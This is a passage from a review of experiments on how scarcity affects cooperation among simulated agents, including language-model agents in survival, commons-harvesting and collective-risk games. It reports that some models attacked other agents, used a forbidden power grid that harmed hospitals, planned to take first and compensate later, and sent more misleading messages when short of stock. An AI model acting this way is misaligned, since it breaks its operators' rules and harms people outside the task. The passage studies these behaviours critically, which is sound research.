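The claim about extreme stress is also weaker than it sounds. Each wave began with a period of plenty, which lasted 5,000 of the 10,000 steps when there was only one wave. The difference between altruistic and selfish populations was clearest early in the simulations, so the altruism seen with long waves may have evolved before the shortage began. When shortage was constant, every population died within 2,000 steps. Plots then yielded about 0.3 units per step on average, while each household needed 0.5, so sharing could not have saved every household.

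In every other case, the average chance of agreeing to share ended between 40% and 60%. Both papers suggest that a middle course between altruism and selfishness works best. But random mutations alone would push a value that can lie anywhere between 0 and 100% towards an average of 50%, so selection may have had little effect. Households with higher status were also more likely to be chosen as parents, and giving away surplus food didn't lower a household's status, since status counted recent gifts as well as current holdings.

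NeoCOOP provides little evidence about learned cooperation, even in the version with reinforcement learning, because households learned from experience only whether to forage or farm. They either inherited their willingness to share or copied it from others.

### Agents trained only by reward

An agent trained only by reward can learn some of what selection produces in these models. Suppose a learner can earn 3 per step by cooperating with a partner, or take 5 once and cause the partner to starve, after which it earns nothing. Cooperating is better whenever the learner's discount factor is above 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 300 from cooperation and 5 from exploitation. But if the program replaces each starved partner by the next step, the return from exploitation rises to 500. Researchers who bring dead agents back to keep a simulation running may therefore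 remove the learner's incentive to keep its partner alive.

Other effects require selection or an equivalent process. Starvation can't make a population more cooperative if every agent returns with the same policy, but it could if training replaced unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones. An agent rewarded only for its own energy has no reason to feed its offspring, however closely related they are. Evolution could supply a reason by shaping the reward, as it shaped the rewards of Kanagawa and Doya's prey. A parent that inherited a reward for seeing its infant fed could learn to feed it within its lifetime.

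## Language-model agents under survival pressure

Taylor-Davies and colleagues' agents, which evolved to feed their infants, each kept the same neural network for life, and networks changed only from parent to offspring. In most experiments with language-model agents, the network does not change at all. The model's developer trained it long before the experiment, largely on text that people wrote. A researcher describes a situation to the model in words and lists the available actions, and a program carries out the action the model chooses.

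An agent that starves therefore learns nothing from it, so these experiments show only how an already trained model reacts to a description of hardship. Agents can adjust during a run if the researcher keeps showing them a record of earlier rounds, but that record disappears when the run ends. In *The Energy Society*, agents without such a record chose the hardest jobs 57% of the time, compared with 38% for agents that had one, probably because they couldn't see how often they had failed.

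### Counts and rates of trade

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether language-model agents cooperate more under harsher conditions. The title refers to a law in psychology that performance is best at moderate levels of stress. Sixteen agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared a grid of 81 squares. Each turn, an agent used up a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and could gather food or tokens, move, attack, offer a trade, rest or train. It died when it had no food left.

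Pasichnyk raised the upkeep from 2 to 7 and kept everything else the same:

| Upkeep per turn | Completed trades | Attacks | Agents alive at the end | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation follows an inverted U, with a peak where agents are in real danger but still have time to trade. This looks like the hump-shaped curves that some ecologists have found in plants. But agents that die early have fewer chances to do anything, so the totals mix up how willing agents were to trade with how long they lived. Dividing by the number of actions gives a different picture (the figures for an upkeep of 2 come from the run with 11 trades):

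| Upkeep per turn | Total actions | Trade offers per 100 actions | Completed trades per 100 actions | Attacks per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 648 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 537 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 419 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 308 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 201 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

Completed trades still peaked at an upkeep of 5 but were more than twice as common at the harshest level as at the mildest. Agents offered trades most often at the harshest level, but only about 8 of their 19 offers succeeded, compared with about 29 of 35 at an upkeep of 5, perhaps because few agents had anything to spare. The steep fall in attacks also mostly disappears, because agents at the harshest level were almost as aggressive as the others but had less time to fight.

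Even these rates aren't fully comparable, because the run with an upkeep of 7 covers only the first 20 turns, when agents still had some of their starting supplies, while most of the others cover 60 turns. Comparing the first 20 turns of every run would be fairer.

Food was also short at the mildest level. Eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, or 24 in total, but 16 agents with an upkeep of 2 needed 32. The experiment therefore shows what happened as a shortage got worse, but not how the agents would behave with plenty of food.

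The peak depends on a single run, because only the mildest level was run twice. Those two runs produced 11 and 12 trades, which Pasichnyk takes as a sign that chance matters little. But two trial runs of an earlier version of the program, with the same upkeep and number of food sites, produced 37 and 4 trades. If results can vary that much, one run with 29 trades is weak evidence of a peak.

In four other runs, Pasichnyk raised the upkeep to between 8 and 15 and reduced the number of food sites. These games lasted 5 to 10 turns. Movement made up 56–68% of actions, although the paper describes a collapse to "movement-only" behaviour. Agents attacked one another in all four runs and completed at least one trade in three of them.

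### Attacks, theft and restraint

Trade benefits both sides, so it doesn't show whether an agent would harm another to survive. In the test by Masumori and Ikegami, where two agents had little energy and no food, GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. Six other models fell between these extremes. The researchers also repeated the test with one extra sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game:

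| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami see the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, which models may have absorbed from human writing. The effect of the extra sentence makes this harder to accept for GPT-4o, since a strong instinct shouldn't depend so much on whether the scenario is called a game. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

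The test also gave the agents little reason to cooperate. Each started with 20 units of energy and lost at least 1 per step. With no food, an agent could gain energy only from the other agent, so sharing could only change which one died first. Because no trial included food, we can't tell whether scarcity caused the attacks. In a larger simulation with food, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, but that simulation differed in many other ways.

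*Survival at Any Cost?* varied scarcity. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give one another power, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Their instructions made survival the main goal but also called the grid forbidden and warned that using it harmed people.

Each agent needed about 12.5 units to survive. In the scarcest setting, each started with 10 and the battery held another 10, so equal shares would have saved all four. In the other two settings the agents started with 15 or 30 units each and needed no more. The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times per setting. The results for six of them show the range:

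| Model | Uses of the grid per run, starting with 30 units | Starting with 15 | Starting with 10 | Agents that survived, starting with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

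The heaviest users took more from the grid when they started with less. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B, most of the increase came as the starting amount fell from 30 to 15 units, a range in which nobody needed extra power. These models seem to have reacted more to a lower number in the description than to an actual threat to survival. Six of the 11 models showed no significant change with scarcity, and results differed much more between models than between settings.

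Claude 3.5 Haiku's restraint protected the hospitals, but its agents didn't cooperate with one another. They never gave each other power, and fewer than half survived a shortage that equal shares would have solved. Seven of the 11 models made no gifts in any setting. Both agents had to spend a turn moving to a particular room before one could give to the other, so some agents may have failed to arrange a meeting rather than refused to help.

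Shortage may also affect honesty. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents that traded with one another in a long-running simulated market. An agent's odds of sending a misleading or otherwise misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when its stock was low. If 10% of messages were misaligned at other times, about 15% would be misaligned when stock was low. The link was weaker when other language models judged the messages, with odds ratios of 1.36 and 1.31, neither of which was statistically significant. Shortages weren't assigned at random, so agents that managed their stock badly may also have been more careless about what they wrote.

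### Harvesting a shared stock

Language models have also played games in which agents can exhaust their food supply. Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to run agents in Commons Harvest, an apple-gathering game from DeepMind's Melting Pot test suite (*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, 2024). As in Perolat and colleagues' game, eating a tree's last apple kills the tree, and agents can temporarily remove one another from play.

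Three agents normally shared six trees, but in a harsher version they shared one tree in a small space where all of them could see it. The researchers told the agents to be cooperative or selfish, or gave them no personality, and ran ten simulations of each version. With one tree, no group harvested sustainably. Cooperative agents kept the tree alive slightly longer but didn't earn noticeably more.

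With six trees, agents told to be cooperative earned the least, mainly because they rarely attacked anyone. They seem to have taken cooperation to mean not attacking, even though removing a greedy harvester can protect the trees. The instruction hardly changed how often agents went for the last apple on a tree. In another test, all the agents were told that one of them, Pedro, was selfish, and the other two aimed 86% of their attacks at him. So the agents could use attacks to protect the trees when told which agent was selfish.

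*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simpler commons game in which five agents share a stock, such as the fish in a lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which used a version without discussion between agents, the stock holds at most 100 units and whatever remains after each harvest doubles. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

Five agents can each take 10 units per round from a full lake of 100 indefinitely, because the remaining 50 double before the next round. If each takes 12, or 20% more, the stock falls to 40 and recovers only to 80. A second such harvest leaves 20, which double to 40. The agents then try to take 60, which empties the lake in the third round.

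Most models failed in GovSim, and even the best kept the stock from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a later study of agents with unequal power, attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a prompt meant to fix this by telling agents how much they can all take before next month's stock shrinks. If the explanation is right, failure in GovSim reflects weak arithmetic and foresight more than selfishness.

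GovSim's standard lake can feed everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, added fisheries that can't. Each of five agents needed seven fish per round, or 35 in total, and an agent that ran out of fish and savings had to leave for good. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs of each model in each setting:

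| Fishery | Sustainable catch by the end | Runs in which nobody starved, without laws | Runs in which nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seemed to help only when there were enough fish, and that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The harsher fishery also tested planning as well as goodwill. It started with plenty of fish and then shrank, so agents needed to save fish early for a shortage they hadn't yet experienced.

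The fatal fishery could still feed exactly four agents, so expelling one member in time would have saved the rest. The agents often proposed expulsions but almost always voted them down. Of the 118 proposals whose previews named the agents to be expelled, 91 would have removed at least two at once, more than necessary, and only one of those 91 passed.

Two changes raised the share of fatal runs in which no agent starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the agents more time to reason, and they avoided starvation by expelling members. The other gave the group 100 units of shared savings, and all five agents survived in ten of the 11 runs without starvation. The savings therefore let agents solve the shortage by sharing, which they could not do when the fishery had nothing to spare.

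Votes also depended on how Rehm presented a law. When a preview named the agent that the law would immediately expel, agents approved the law 8% of the time. When the expulsion would happen later and the preview named no one, they approved the law 55% of the time. Most agents that saw the second version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

### Telling agents whose interests matter

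Researchers can give a language-model agent a new goal with one sentence in its prompt, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent needs a new reward and retraining. That sentence often has a larger effect than environmental harshness on whether the agents cooperate or compete.

*The Energy Society* tested both. It put five small models in a world where writing used up energy and larger models paid more for each word. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and each could attempt one per round for 30 rounds. An agent that ran out of energy shut down until another agent donated some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, offered 12 or 6 jobs per round, and ran each combination five times. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were donations:

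| Goal and number of jobs | Gemma4-E4B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own energy, 12 jobs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own energy, 6 jobs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group energy, 12 jobs | 29% | 3% | 9% | 13% | 0% |
| Group energy, 6 jobs | 24% | 3% | 13% | 13% | 6% |

Halving the number of jobs barely changed how much agents gave, and its effect on survival varied by model. Among agents with the selfish goal, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. Qwen3-8B shut down sooner when jobs were scarce, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer. But the shortage was mild, since five agents still had six jobs to choose from.

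In another version, where larger models used no more energy per word than smaller ones, no agent shut down and none donated, even when told to maximise the group's energy. Agents therefore donated only when they had been told to care about the group and some of its members were running out of energy.

A high rate of helping isn't always good for the group, and here it wasn't very effective. The smaller models mostly revived the two largest, which used more energy than they earned and soon shut down again. With 12 jobs and the group goal, every model used more energy than it earned, and some of the donors shut down as well.

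In Rehm's study, the effect of agents' goals also depended on scarcity. In a separate test, agents voted on a law that would permanently remove one named member, sometimes the voter itself. Without further instructions, agents accepted their own removal 4% of the time in the abundant fishery, 8% in the tight one and 34% in the fatal one. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised the figure in the fatal fishery to 91%, while a sentence about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The same sentences made little difference in the abundant fishery, where removing a member would save no one.

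This is some of the clearest evidence that scarcity can make language-model agents more willing to sacrifice themselves. The sentence about duty made them only slightly more willing to remove someone else, so it didn't just make them approve of every removal. But the agents were answering a single question about a described situation, and nothing happened to them afterwards.

Instructions can reduce harm to outsiders as well. In its scarcest setting, *Survival at Any Cost?* added a passage telling agents that they felt guilty after using the forbidden grid and satisfied after sharing power. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents then used the grid 8.5 times per run instead of 36 and made 5.5 gifts per run instead of none. Grid use by Qwen 2.5 72B fell less, from 31.3 to 20.8. Some agents planned to take the power first and make up for it later.

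### Newer models and the risk of disaster

Many of these experiments used models that are now old. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer ones, chosen because companies might run them in large numbers. Six copies of a model played a collective-risk game, in which each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, every player risked losing everything it had left.

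A player that contributes its fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 but may lose it all in a disaster. At a 10% risk of disaster, contributing nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, so the target isn't worth reaching. At a 90% risk, it leaves 4, so everyone does better if the group reaches the target. The average payoffs are equal at a 50% risk.

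The researchers ran ten games per model at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 100%. Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every level above zero. Grok 4.20 contributed much more, often after the group had already reached the target. The original human players responded to the risk: half of their groups reached the target at a 90% risk, and none did at 10%. The trained agents in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* also contributed more as the risk rose.

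A very cautious player might contribute even at a low risk. But four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero, which helped no one. The researchers then replaced loaded words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, which made little difference for most models. Adding a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered had a larger effect:

| Model | Average contribution at zero risk, original instructions | Zero risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
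|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its fair share at high risk. For most of the other models, the selfish goal affected contributions mainly when there was no risk.

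Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers asked separately which strategy paid more on average, three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually answered correctly, and their answers differed between low and high risk. Under the original instructions, they still contributed almost the same amount at both risk levels. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be an obvious default, or that training encourages models to do their share.

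A fixed habit of contributing exactly a fair share is also fragile. All-Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the others had contributed nothing extra to make up for it.

The models didn't learn, but their users could still select among them by keeping whichever earned the most. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if agents kept copying higher earners. In a population of six, all playing in one group, Qwen3-235B did best because it contributed less than the others. At a 90% risk, this selection would lower the group's chance of reaching the target to 47%, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best at moderate and high risk.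 An agent that contributes less can earn more than the rest of its group while lowering its own payoff, so outearning its group isn't always enough in a larger population.
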